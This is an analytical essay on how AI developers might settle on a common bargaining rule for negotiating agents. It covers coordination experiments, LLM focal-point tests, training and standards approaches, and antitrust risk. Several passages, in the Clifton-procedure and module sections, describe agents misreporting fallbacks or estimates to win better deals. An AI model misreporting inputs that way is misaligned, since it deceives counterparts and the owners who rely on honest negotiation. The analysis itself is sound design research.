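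If an agent is a neural network, its commitment may be encoded across millions of parameters, and agents from other developers may be unable to read it unless the developers have prepared for this. Even a perfect inspection would show only the preferences the owner gave the agent. Where the bargain allows, developers can rely less on these preferences by using quantities that others can check, such as computing hours, invoices and signed offers.

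## How developers could settle on one rule before deployment

Honest inputs are of little use if two agents apply different rules to them, so developers still have to choose a rule together. The choice affects how much each agent gets. In the project example, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives A 5.81 and the Nash rule gives it 5, so a developer that knew its agents would usually be in A's position would prefer the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Torges argues that developers are better placed to agree than their more capable successors will be, because they know less about whom each rule will favour.

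### The argument from ignorance

Today's developers are unsure what they will want from their agents, which rule they would endorse on reflection and what an agreement would lead to. This uncertainty makes the candidate rules closer in expected value, but it doesn't make conflict look less harmful. A developer therefore expects to gain much more from having a common rule than from getting the one it prefers. This resembles a pure coordination problem, which people can usually solve by talking, even without binding commitments.

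The project example shows roughly how much ignorance this takes. Suppose two developers must choose one rule for many such projects, and each will be in A's position in some and in B's in the rest. The table shows each developer's average payoff per project, with the first developer's payoff listed first.

| Rule | Each in A's position half the time | First in A's position 60% of the time | First in A's position 80% of the time |
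|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 8, 2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 4.65, 4.65 | 4.88, 4.42 | 5.35, 3.95 |
| Nash | 4.58, 4.58 | 4.67, 4.50 | 4.83, 4.33 |
| Egalitarian | 4.55, 4.55 | 4.55, 4.55 | 4.55, 4.55 |

Both developers rank the rules in the same order, and so have nothing to bargain over, as long as each expects to be in A's position between about 45.5 and 54.5 per cent of the time. Outside that range, one developer's ranking is the exact reverse of the other's, but the conflict can still be mild. At 60 per cent, the second developer loses only 0.13 by accepting Kalai-Smorodinsky instead of the egalitarian rule, compared with more than 4 if the talks failed.

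Torges thinks human psychology helps too. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains and respond weakly to the size of a prize, so they will probably care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning a larger share of a vast future. He expects both biases to be weaker in AI systems.

Human negotiators may not know where the Pareto frontier lies. Torges quotes Oran Young, a scholar of international agreements, who argued in 1989 that negotiators who know the frontier immediately turn to tactics for reaching the point they prefer. Those who don't know it have to explore options together, which makes a stalemate less likely, although they may miss some gains.

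### Choosing rules before knowing one's position

Buchanan and Tullock made a similar argument about constitutions in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). People who can't tell which side of future votes they will be on have reason to support voting rules that work well in general, so they might agree unanimously on how to make laws even if they would never do so on a particular law. The uncertainty is real, and it comes from the number of decisions the rule will cover and how long it will last. By the same logic, developers should find it easier to agree on a rule for thousands of encounters than on one for next month's contract.

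Harsanyi and Rawls instead imagined people who don't know which position they will occupy. Harsanyi, writing in the 1950s, supposed that a person with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position would choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), put the parties behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides even the probabilities, and concluded that they would protect the worst-off position. Rawls was discussing the basic institutions of a society, not single deals, but both arguments can be applied to the project example. Harsanyi's reasoning favours the utilitarian rule, which gives an average of 5, and Rawls's favours the egalitarian rule, which gives the worse position 4.55 instead of 0.

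Two developers who know equally little about their prospects could still disagree because they treat risk differently. This disagreement is probably easier to resolve than a conflict of interest, since neither is trying to gain at the other's expense.

### What leading developers can already predict

Real developers know how much computing power and money they have and how many users they serve. A company with spare clusters can expect its agents to have good fallback payoffs. In the cluster example, when the agents split only what the deal added, having 20 hours elsewhere raised A's share from 50 hours to 60. A company in A's position can prefer that method without forecasting anything about AI.

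A rich company can usually afford to take risks and wait, and under the Nash rule, parties more willing to take risks get better terms. Such a company has reason to oppose a standard that treats all owners as equally willing. A company with many users would gain if the standard counted each user as a party, just as an owner would gain by sending several agents if each one counted.

Most of these predictions concern the inputs to the rule. Companies will find it harder to predict whether Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky will suit them, because that depends on the shape of the Pareto frontier in future deals. In the project example, the party with the poorer prospects does better under Nash, but in Steinerberger's extreme case it does better under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Torges's premise is therefore more plausible for the formula than for the fallback payoffs or the definition of a party. It will become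 less plausible as developers collect records of their agents' deals and work out what each rule would have earned them.

### The regress objection

If developers or their agents do prefer different rules, they need a procedure for choosing among them, and that procedure will also favour some developers over others. Even a lottery does this, because the expected payoffs depend on which rules are included. If A and B draw one of the four rules at random for the project, A can expect 6.34 and B 3.05. If they first remove the utilitarian rule, A can expect 5.12 and B 4.07. They would have to bargain over the list before drawing from it, and any procedure for settling the list would raise the same difficulty. Torges points out that any common prior will likewise favour one system over another.

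An agent could avoid the regress by accepting any Pareto-optimal deal its counterpart proposes, but Torges doubts that developers would release an agent so easy to exploit.

### Van Damme's contest between rules

*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) introduces a game that seems to offer developers a way to settle on one rule. Each party names a rule, and repeated cuts reconcile their claims. In the project example, the cuts reduced A's Kalai-Smorodinsky claim to its Nash payoff and left B's Nash claim unchanged.

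B's claim stayed the same because the Nash rule is independent of irrelevant alternatives. No cut removes the Nash deal, so the rule keeps selecting it. A party that names the Nash rule can therefore keep claiming its Nash payoff until the other party's claim falls. Both parties can do this, and because the Nash deal is on the Pareto frontier, neither can get more without the other getting less.

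But the parties must first agree on which rules they may name. Van Damme admits only rules that satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry, independence of utility scale and risk sensitivity, which roughly means that a party never loses when its opponent becomes more cautious. Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky qualify. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules don't, because they depend on the scale of utility. If a party names either one, the contest can stall. If A names the utilitarian rule and B names Nash, A claims 10 in every round and B claims 4.17. If A names Nash and B names the egalitarian rule, the claims stay at 5 and 4.55. A developer that believes in equal gains would therefore have to give up the egalitarian rule before the contest began.

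The parties must also accept this way of reconciling claims, and there are others. For example, they could start by keeping whatever both proposals grant. Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash both give A at least 5 and B at least 3.49. If the parties use those amounts as new fallback payoffs and apply their rules again, both rules select the same deal, worth 5.41 to A and 3.83 to B. A would do better under this procedure by naming Kalai-Smorodinsky than by naming Nash, so A would prefer this procedure and B would prefer van Damme's. Under either procedure, the parties must use the same figures for their utilities, fallback payoffs and possible deals.

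Van Damme's model thus moves the dispute up a level, from the choice of rule to the choice of procedure. In this case the stakes shrink, from 0.81 for A in the choice between the two rules to 0.41 in the choice between the two procedures. If they kept shrinking at each level, the parties would soon have more to lose than to gain by continuing the dispute. But the stakes need not shrink. In the lottery, striking one rule off the list left A 1.22 worse off.

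### Whether agents could reason their way to a rule

The parties might instead settle on a rule by argument. Torges imagines advanced agents looking for the correct axioms, or at least ones both can tolerate. This could narrow the options quickly. If both insist on independence of utility scale, for example, only two of the four rules remain, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky.

Some work on how to choose between rules also supports the Nash solution. Vartiainen (2007) notes that Border and Segal proposed axioms for an arbitrator's preferences over bargaining solutions and that their analysis supports Nash's. Vartiainen's own axioms cover the choice of both a fallback and an outcome, and also lead to maximising the Nash product.

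Yet people who have thought carefully about which bargaining solution to use still disagree. Peitler rejects both Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky in favour of relative utilitarianism, while Treutlein prefers Nash. Agents that are better at mathematics could not settle this by proving more theorems, because a theorem shows which rule follows from which axioms, and the disagreement is over which axioms to accept. Each agent would also have a motive to be persuaded by the axioms that favour its owner. By the time agents could take up the question, as Torges points out, training may have fixed their preferences over rules, either by accident or because their developers were racing to commit first.

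### Focal points and small conflicts of interest

Perhaps developers don't need to agree on reasons if one rule stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). For example, two army commanders who can't communicate might both halt at a river because each expects the other to see it as the obvious place to stop. The river may leave one side with better land, but the other side accepts the line because it expects no other line to hold.

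Schelling thought the same would happen when the parties can talk. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) explain his reasoning in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*. If talks have a deadline, each side must choose at the last moment without hearing from the other. If both know which outcome would stand out at that moment, neither has reason to accept less beforehand.

Experiments show that focal points work well until the parties' interests diverge. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008), paired players chose X or Y without communicating and won money only if their choices matched. When every match paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, which implies that two randomly paired players would match 64 per cent of the time. In other versions, one player earned more if both chose X, and the other earned more if both chose Y. With payoffs of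 $5 and $5.10, the expected rate of matching fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from tossing coins. It was 46 per cent with $5 and $6, and 47 per cent with $5 and $10.

Players mismatched for different reasons depending on the size of the payoff difference. When the difference was 10 cents, the players whom X favoured were less likely to choose it than the other players were. With larger differences, most players in both roles chose the option that paid them more.

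This result counts against the argument from ignorance, because a remaining difference of 2 per cent was enough to disrupt coordination. Higher stakes may not help either. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger payoffs improved coordination on the salient label when the players' interests coincided, but made no difference when those interests conflicted. However, they scaled all the payoffs together, so their experiment doesn't test Torges's argument that the loss from failure grows relative to the difference between the rules.

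### Claims on a bargaining table

*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) uses a game that looks more like bargaining than the task of matching X to X does. Two players see a board of 9 by 9 squares, with a base for each player and discs worth different amounts of money. Each player claims discs without seeing the other's claims. If they don't claim any of the same discs, both keep what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing.

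With two discs, one near each base, the obvious convention is to take the nearer one. For comparison, the researchers used boards on which both discs were equally far from both bases. The table shows the players' expected earnings as a percentage of the total available.

| Values of the two discs | One disc near each base | Discs equally far from both bases |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4 | 46.7 |
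| 6 and 5 | 64.8 | 48.6 |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4 | 45.7 |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9 | 35.0 |

The convention still helped when one disc was worth slightly more than the other, but it had almost no effect when the discs were worth 10 and 1. An obvious rule should therefore help developers more if it doesn't leave any of them much worse off than another rule would.

A later version of the experiment comes closer to testing the argument from ignorance. In *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017) varied what players knew about the discs' values, expecting them to follow the convention more readily when conflicts of interest were hidden. Players who knew only their own values coordinated no better than players who knew they were in conflict, and if anything did worse. They seemed unable to ignore what they knew about their own payoffs, although it couldn't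 help them coordinate. When neither player knew who would gain from which disc, the convention worked better, but not as well as when there was no possible conflict.

A developer that can predict which rule suits it, but not which suits its rival, is much like the players who knew only their own values, so its partial ignorance may help less than Torges hopes. But those players couldn't talk and played for small sums, while developers could spend months negotiating.

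Another experiment suggests that inequality hinders agreement less when the same player gains more from every option. In the "pizza night game", a couple must choose the same one of two pizza restaurants, and the wife will enjoy the meal more than her husband at either. Isoni and colleagues report that players agreed more often in this game than in the Battle of the Sexes, even with payoffs of 17 and 4. If one developer will do better under every candidate rule, the others may resent it, but the developers will find it easier to settle on a rule than if each rule favored a different developer.

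When players could in effect talk, by revising visible claims for 90 seconds, they seldom left any discs unclaimed. They looked for the least unequal division that assigned every disc, and proximity only decided who got the larger share. Isoni and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, also find that players sometimes decline an advantage that proximity would give them. Equality might therefore influence negotiations between developers more than any incidental feature of the rules.

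### Whether the Nash rule or an equal split stands out more

Treutlein argues that the Nash rule is a natural focal point. He is writing about civilisations that can't communicate, so each must choose a rule that the others would also find. The Nash rule has a simple formula, plausible axioms and more support from models of bargaining than the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. For example, *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) derives it both from impatience and from the risk that talks will break down. Treutlein's searches for Nash with terms such as "noncooperative" also returned more than ten times as many papers as his searches for Kalai-Smorodinsky. He admits that this may be partly because Nash is famous and his solution came first. Those causes matter less for developers, who need a rule that stands out to people who have read the same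 literature.

Outside economics, an equal split is more familiar, and it doesn't require measuring utilities. It can attract people even when it wastes money. In one game in the 2017 paper, two players had to choose the same pair of payoffs from (10, 9), (9, 10) and (9, 9). The third option was no better than the others for either player, but 69 per cent chose it. When the third option was changed to (9, 8), only 5.6 per cent chose it.

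People can disagree about what to split equally. In experiments by Roth and colleagues, two players divided 100 lottery points, and each point gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize. Suppose the prizes are $20 and $5. The Nash rule gives each player 50 points whatever the prizes are worth. For both players to have expected winnings of $4, the player with the $20 prize needs 20 points and the other needs 80. Isoni and colleagues report that players mostly chose 50 points each when they knew only their own prizes, and often moved towards equal expected winnings when they knew both. Disclosing more about the parties' payoffs can therefore change which split looks equal to them.

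Contributions create a similar ambiguity. In a game by Mehta and colleagues, two players had to pool four aces to earn £10, then divide it by each naming a demand at the same time. When one player held three aces and the other held one, about half the players in each position demanded £5. But 24 per cent of those with three aces demanded £6, and 12 per cent demanded £7.50. At these rates, at least 17 per cent of random pairs would have demanded more than £10 in total. A developer that supplies three quarters of the computing power for a joint project might likewise think it deserves more than half.

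Ideas of a fair offer also vary between cultures. Torges cites research on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Average offers by Western students ranged from 42 to 48 per cent, compared with 25 to 57 per cent across fifteen small-scale societies. An American and a Chinese developer may each assume a different rule and think it too obvious to state.

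Developers could avoid much of this by specifying that the parties gain equal amounts of money wherever they can pay each other. The Nash rule and the equal split then give the same result, so neither side has to give up its focal point. Where payments aren't possible, the Nash rule is a good opening proposal because it is well known, but the experiments give little reason to expect separate teams to settle on it without talking to each other.

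### Whether language models see the same focal points

If developers left the choice to their agents, the agents would need to find the same options obvious. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that researchers had earlier put to about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each player tried to choose the same answer as an unseen partner. In the main comparison, which combined models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, the models were competitive with the people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models of the same family coordinated better than this mixed group.

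Some of the failures were odd. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people favoured 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, often produced a long argument and then chose the first option, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. These open-weight models are well behind the current frontier, but a lack of ability isn't the only difficulty. Aharon and colleagues point out that two players have no common focal point if each finds a different equilibrium more salient.

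Telling the models whose conventions to follow was the most useful remedy. When the prompt placed the model and its partner in Nottingham, they coordinated at least as well as humans. This supports having developers choose the convention, since the models did better with a stated convention than without one.

The researchers also used a version of the bargaining table in which each player assigns every disc to one player or the other. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both players lose 20 per cent of its value. The researchers compared GPT-oss-120B's choices with recorded choices by students. The results table shows the players' combined payoffs over all the games.

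| Strategy paired with the students' choices | Strategy plays first role | Strategy plays second role |
|---|---|---|
| Claim every disc | 26.4 | 29.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 60.8 | 61.3 |
| Give each disc to the nearer player | 65.6 | 75.7 |

Two students together earned 51.5, so the model did better than a typical student. The fixed convention, which needs no intelligence, did better still. Telling GPT-oss-120B to maximise its own payoff reduced that payoff slightly, from 28.5 to 27.3. However, proximity is an obvious convention in this game, and the model never played against another developer's model, so the results don't show what would happen if two agents found different fairness rules obvious.

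### Who moves first

Developers who can't agree on a rule might still end up with the same one if one of them chooses first. Torges compares three versions of a game between two developers, assuming both know about the problem and can solve it technically.

If both developers choose simultaneously, theory doesn't predict whether they will coordinate. This is likely in a close race, when each fixes its design before seeing the other's. If one developer clearly moves first, the other does best to follow. For instance, once A's developer has irrevocably built in Kalai-Smorodinsky, B's developer can either accept 3.49 per project or insist on Nash and get nothing in a demand game.

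A public announcement by one developer might be enough to get the others to adopt the same rule. Isoni and colleagues describe a Battle of the Sexes experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which successful coordination paid one player 600 points and the other 200. When both chose simultaneously, they reached the first player's favourite outcome in 19 per cent of cases. When the first player chose earlier, the figure rose to 62 per cent, even though the second player couldn't see the choice. When the first player could send a non-binding message, it rose to 96 per cent. A developer that published its rule early could therefore strongly influence the others, but this also gives every developer a reason to rush. Torges adds that a developer far enough ahead to be sure others would follow might be so powerful that it no longer needed to bargain.

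The third version covers developers that release a series of models. They can learn from failed encounters and adjust their agents until they work together, perhaps without identifying the cause. But each may refuse to adjust in the hope that the other will. Suppose every release brings one project, A's developer insists on Kalai-Smorodinsky, and B's developer must decide whether to give in. If B holds out for Nash, it loses 3.49 in the first release. If A then gives way, B gains 0.68 in each later release, so it comes out ahead after six later releases. If B insisted on Nash and A held out for Kalai-Smorodinsky, A would lose 5 at first and gain 0.81 in each later release once B gave way, so it would come out ahead after seven.

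If both hold out, they lose the whole value of the project with each release. An agreement that expired after six releases would remove the incentive to hold out in this example, because neither side would have time to recover its losses. But Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning supports a longer agreement, since developers find it harder to predict whom a rule will favour over sixty releases than over six. A longer agreement also makes it more valuable for each side to get the rule it prefers.

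## Writing the rule into standards and into agents

Developers who settle on a rule still have to get their agents to follow it. Torges doubts that they could set the rule directly with current machine learning, because how an agent divides gains may be only implicit in what it has learned. He expects developers to coordinate instead on things they control, such as training rewards, instructions for the people who rate an agent's behaviour, written guidelines or a separate bargaining component. In *Collaborative game specification*, Clifton (2021) proposes a procedure in which the agents first agree on a description of their situation.

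| Where the rule enters | What developers would standardise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | The welfare function, the practice problems and the response to deviations | The reward code, and the finished agent's choices in test problems |
| Raters' instructions | The part of the raters' manual that covers bargaining | The manual, and whether different developers' raters approve the same deals |
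| Published guidelines | The wording of the rule and the situations it covers | The text, and the agent's answers to sample problems |
| Bargaining module | The program, its version and its inputs | The program's output on known problems, and logs of whether the agent followed it |
| Collaborative game specification | The format of the agents' reports, the method of combining them and the rule to apply | The reports and the calculation, but not whether the reports were honest |

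### Rewards, raters and written guidelines

To teach an agent the Nash rule, a developer could reward it in many practice negotiations with the product of the two parties' gains. But different rules lead to deals with nearly the same reward. In the project example, the reward is 20.8 for the Nash deal, 20.7 for the egalitarian deal and 20.3 for the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal. An agent in A's position that has learned to collect 97 per cent of the possible reward may therefore be asking for its Kalai-Smorodinsky share. In a demand game, it would then get nothing against an agent that has learned the Nash rule exactly. Developers could instead reward closeness to the agreed deal, but only in practice problems that they have already solved.

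An outsider can read the reward code to see what the developer intended, but the agent may have learned something different, as did some of the agents that Stastny and colleagues trained. A useful test of the agent would therefore concentrate on problems where the candidate rules give clearly different answers.

*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (Singh, 2026) argues that training signals alone can't reliably make agents bargain fairly. It cites one experiment in which rewarding agents for their own gains destroyed the balance between the two sides, but another in which a better choice of training tasks largely restored it. The result is therefore sensitive to the details of training, which is a problem for developers who share a reward but not a training method.

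Many developers also train their models on human raters' judgements of which answers are better. Torges suggests that developers could give their raters the same instructions for bargaining problems. The instructions would need worked answers, since nobody can tell from a transcript alone that A should have asked for 5 rather than 5.81. Raters left to their own sense of fairness would probably disagree, as the players in Roth's lottery experiments did over whether to equalise points or expected winnings. An auditor could send the same transcripts to two developers' raters and compare the scores.

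Written guidelines are the easiest of these to publish and compare. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. This rules out some tactics, but two Claude models that followed it could still disagree about whether A should get 5 or 5.81. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec dealt mainly with whose instructions a model should follow and where it should refuse. Neither text contained a formula for dividing gains.

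A new clause's rank in these documents matters as much as its wording. In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's firm rules outranked the instructions of the business deploying the model, which outranked the user's. If developers wrote the shared rule as a default that users could change, an owner could cancel it by telling the agent to get the best price it can. If they wrote it as a firm rule, the agent would sometimes have to refuse its owner's instruction to hold out for more. Companies also revise these documents often, so an agreement would have to commit them to keeping a particular clause and its rank.

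### A module that looks for the Nash deal

Developers could give every agent the same bargaining program instead of teaching a rule to the whole agent. The program would take in the facts of a negotiation and return a deal. Torges notes this could happen without any agreement among developers, if another company built a bargaining module so good that they all chose to use it.

Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar built a program of roughly this kind, described in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026). For each party, it takes a fallback payoff, a budget and a weight for the party's priorities. It is a diffusion model, like many image generators, so it starts from random numbers and removes the noise in steps until it reaches a pair of payoffs.

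A model that only imitated human negotiators would reproduce the poor deals people often accept. During the last 25 to 40 per cent of the steps, the program therefore shifts its estimate in whichever direction most reduces a penalty. In simplified form, the penalty is:

−α × (sum of the logarithms of the gains) + β × (shortfall below the fallbacks) + γ × (overshoot beyond the frontier)

The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. The first part favours a higher product of gains, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The second discourages deals that leave a party worse off than it would be with no agreement, and the third discourages payoffs the parties couldn't reach.

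Singh and colleagues tested the program on artificial problems and on two collections of human negotiations. In CaSiNo, people divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip. In Deal or No Deal, they divided books, hats and balls. The table shows the average product of gains as a percentage of the highest possible product.

| Dataset | Without the adjustment | With the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
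| Artificial problems | 24.3 | 99.5 |
| CaSiNo | 5.6 | 54.2 |
| Deal or No Deal | 67.5 | 88.7 |

With the adjustment, every proposed pair of payoffs gave both parties at least their fallback payoffs. The program's score depended heavily on when it made the adjustment. Adjusting at every step lowered its score on the artificial problems to 59.3 per cent, and adjusting once at the end scored only 5.9 per cent on CaSiNo.

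The results for human negotiations are weaker evidence than they seem. The program treats the Pareto frontier as a quarter circle of radius 1, regardless of what the parties are dividing. The reported products imply that the best possible product was 0.5 in both human datasets, the maximum on that curve when both fallbacks are zero. A program that ignored the negotiation and always returned (0.71, 0.71) would therefore have scored 100 per cent.

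A bargaining solution may also specify a pair of payoffs that no actual deal produces. For example, two campers may have no way to divide three packages of firewood that gives each of them a payoff of exactly 0.71. Singh acknowledges in his later work that converting the payoffs into the nearest real division could leave a party below its fallback, though he found the effect negligible in his tests.

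Two agents with identical copies of such a module could still clash, because each copy starts from random noise and may return different payoffs for the same problem. Developers would have to start both copies from the same random numbers or run a single copy for both parties. The module also needs both parties' fallbacks and priorities as input, which agents have reason to misreport. It handles only two parties. Singh and colleagues provide the code only on request, so outsiders can't simply download and test it.

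Ordinary optimisation software is a better choice than a learned module for problems small enough to write out in full. Singh and colleagues use it to calculate the correct answers for their own tests. It finds the Nash deal exactly, given a full description of the possible payoffs, and anyone can rerun the calculation. A learned module would be useful mainly where nobody can supply that description.

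An outsider couldn't tell from a module's name which rule it follows. In his later paper, Singh uses a similar design for different aims: each party should get at least a proportional share, and the gap between the two payoffs should stay within 0.15. A developer could change the balance between such aims without retraining the model, so a standard would have to specify the weight given to each aim as well as the program.

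### Agreeing on the game first

Even a perfect module gives incompatible answers to agents that enter different figures. In Clifton's procedure, each agent sends the other its model of the situation, covering what each party could do and what each outcome would be worth. Each agent then decides whether the other's model is close enough to its own to be believable. If both accept, they combine the models, for instance by averaging them, and apply an agreed rule to the result. If either refuses, both do what they would have done without the procedure.

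Suppose A and B both want to use a machine first, and both lose if they start at the same time. Their rule is to maximise their total gain, so whoever gains more from going first should do so. Both know that B would gain 3. A estimates its own gain at 3.4, while B estimates A's gain at 2.8, so each concludes that it should go first. If they average their estimates of A's gain, they get 3.1, and A goes first.

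B could lower the average to 2.9 by falsely reporting 2.4. To prevent this, A could refuse any report that differs from its own by more than 0.8. B's honest report differs by 0.6 and passes, while the false one differs by 1.0 and fails. But this limit would also reject honest reports when the agents' estimates happened to be more than 0.8 apart. Clifton accepts this drawback. In the simple version of his procedure, where agents can't verify each other's reports, they must sometimes refuse to cooperate to keep the reports honest.

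In Clifton's example, a game of Chicken in which both agents see slightly wrong payoffs, agents without the procedure crash a quarter of the time. He set the limit for accepting reports by trial and error, and suggests that developers would find a good one through training. They could also train an agent to imitate people who use the procedure, but those people would have to write down models of very complicated situations. Clifton suggests instead extracting a model from a trained agent and testing different ways of reporting it in a simulator.

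A shared description doesn't guarantee peace. For example, two agents that both underestimate the risk of a false alarm might agree to put nuclear weapons on sensitive triggers. Clifton also worries that an agent trained to write down a utility function and maximise it might do the same in other work, where safety researchers have long considered it dangerous. Developers still have to agree on how to combine the reports and which rule to apply to the result, so the procedure makes a shared rule easier to use but doesn't remove the need for one.

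### What agent standards cover so far

Standards for negotiating agents are more than 25 years old, but they have mostly covered the form of the conversation. In the Propose protocol from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2000), one agent makes a proposal and the other accepts or rejects it. FIPA warned developers that they would almost certainly have to elaborate on this pattern. In FIPA's Request protocol, the agent receiving a request decides whether to agree.

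FIPA's Contract Net protocol lets an agent invite bids for a task and choose among them. Programmers who use JADE's *ContractNetInitiator*, a software component that runs the protocol, must themselves write the code that handles the bids. Two developers could follow FIPA's protocols fully and still disagree about which bids are fair.

The best-known current protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), does even less to guide a negotiation. Google released it in April 2025, and Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes the version that became final in March 2026. It standardises four things:

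- an agent card, which lists what an agent can do and how to reach it;
- a task, which passes through states such as working, completed or rejected;
- a message;
- an artifact, which is whatever the task produces.

A client using A2A can't see the other agent's model, memory, tools or plans, so it can't use the protocol to confirm that the other agent contains the shared rule. Because A2A allows extensions, developers could still use agent cards to declare which rule and version an agent supports, but the declaration wouldn't prove that the agent contains the rule.

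Ghumare also describes how A2A coordinates the choice of connection method. An agent lists the methods it supports in order of preference, and the client uses the first one it can handle. Letting one side set the order is acceptable because the protocol requires all the methods to do the same job. Developers couldn't choose a bargaining rule this way, since the agent that wrote the list would put its own favourite first.

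The draft protocol A2CN is specifically for commercial negotiation. According to Tech & Business' *New Protocol Enables AI Agents to Negotiate Commercial Deals Autonomously*, it covers an agent's authority to make deals, session management, the exchange of offers and the recording of transactions. MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else’s* (2026) describes a prototype built on A2A and version 0.2.0 of the A2CN draft, which its publishers say is not ready for production.

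In the demonstration, a retailer's agent needs 100 tents and may pay up to $94 for each. One supplier, Summit, will go as low as $86, and another, Cascade, as low as $89. Both sides run the same rulebook, which covers whose turn it is and which moves are legal. In the standard run, Cascade's final price was $91.68 and Summit's was $92.24, so the buyer chose Cascade.

If the suppliers' limits reflect what a sale really costs them, that choice produced a joint gain of $5 a tent, when a deal with Summit would have produced $8. If both suppliers had split the gain evenly with the buyer, Summit would have charged $90 and Cascade $91.50, and Summit would have won the order. The buyer would have saved $168, but Cascade would have lost the sale.

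The rulebook also left the division of gains to depend on the agents' circumstances. In early trials without a competitive supplier, the price averaged $91.88, and the buyer paid its full $94 in 3 of 20 runs. In later trials, the suppliers had no reason to walk away, and five identical runs all ended at the supplier's lowest price. MACH Alliance's remedy was to give suppliers reasons to refuse, such as another waiting buyer, rather than prescribe a fair price.

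An even split would have required information that the prototype keeps private. The buyer's software fails an automatic test if any private figure, including the $94 limit, appears in an outgoing message. This is sensible for a business that expects hard bargaining, but agents that follow a shared rule need a way to share their limits with each other or with a program they both trust.

Several smaller protocols also mention negotiation. Pier39's *nash.v1* lets shoppers' agents negotiate with a shop's agent, which makes concessions according to the merchant's hidden settings but never goes below a hidden minimum price. Despite its name, the protocol doesn't apply the Nash rule. The payment protocol AP2 lists real-time negotiation between buyers' and sellers' agents as a long-term goal.

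The Concordia Protocol, a small open-source project, comes closer to prescribing a division. Its options for resolving a negotiation range from splitting the difference to searching for a deal on the Pareto frontier. However, it also promises that agents will never have to reveal the worst price they would accept, and the egalitarian rule divides the actual gain, which depends on those prices. Splitting the difference between offers instead rewards extreme demands. If a seller asks for $100 and a buyer offers $80, they settle at $90, but the seller could raise the price to $100 by asking for $120.

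Other projects focus on recording deals. *AGTP-Commerce* (Hood, 2026) proposes a common message format for transactions between agents. *ATXN* (2026) separates records that a neutral party can verify from those that only the two traders vouch for. A202 describes the stages of a negotiation and provides tests of whether software conforms to that description. Developers who had chosen a bargaining solution could use such records and tests to show that their agents applied it, though none of these projects specifies which solution to choose.

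### What official standards bodies are working on

The US government's Agent Standards Initiative, led by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has other priorities. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, at a panel in February 2026, the center's acting director described plans for voluntary standards on agents' security, identity and authorisation. The center also planned sessions with schools, hospitals and financial firms to learn what was keeping them from using agents.

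Representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined the panel, and all supported open standards. The acting director compared the work to the agreement that made car brake lights red. But the choice of color doesn't affect any carmaker's sales, whereas a developer whose customers are mostly sellers cares how agents set prices. The companies' support for common connection standards is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a common rule for dividing gains.

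The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, was at an earlier stage at the start of 2026. The IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) lists questions for a possible working group, such as how agents find each other, what context they share, how users limit agents' permissions and how people stay in control. Its example is an agent that books a restaurant table, which has to agree on a time but hardly has to divide any gains. About 125 people attended a meeting on these questions in Montreal, and roughly as many joined online.

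Torges also sees standards bodies as useful because a forum that handles several issues at once lets companies trade concessions across them. For example, a developer that prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule might accept the Nash rule in return for its preferred security standard. This trade is easier to arrange in a body that already deals with both subjects than in a meeting about bargaining alone.

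### When a shared rule becomes price-fixing

A rule for dividing the gain between a buyer and a seller also sets a price. Suppose two sellers can each supply a part at a cost of 40, and a buyer would pay up to 100. If the sellers compete, each undercuts the other until the price is close to 40. But if both use agents that split the gain evenly and treat the buyer's fallback as buying nothing, both ask for 70, so the sellers get a cartel's price without speaking to each other.

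The result changes if the buyer's fallback includes rival offers. The second seller's price of 70 then gives the buyer a gain of 30 to fall back on. The first seller's agent splits only the remaining 30 and asks for 55. The second can respond with 47.50, and the price keeps falling towards 40. A standard would therefore have to count rival offers as fallbacks to avoid suppressing competition in this case.

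In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who fix prices can't defend themselves by showing that the prices were reasonable. The Supreme Court said in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that agreeing on a formula can count as fixing a price. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition, including indirect price-fixing.

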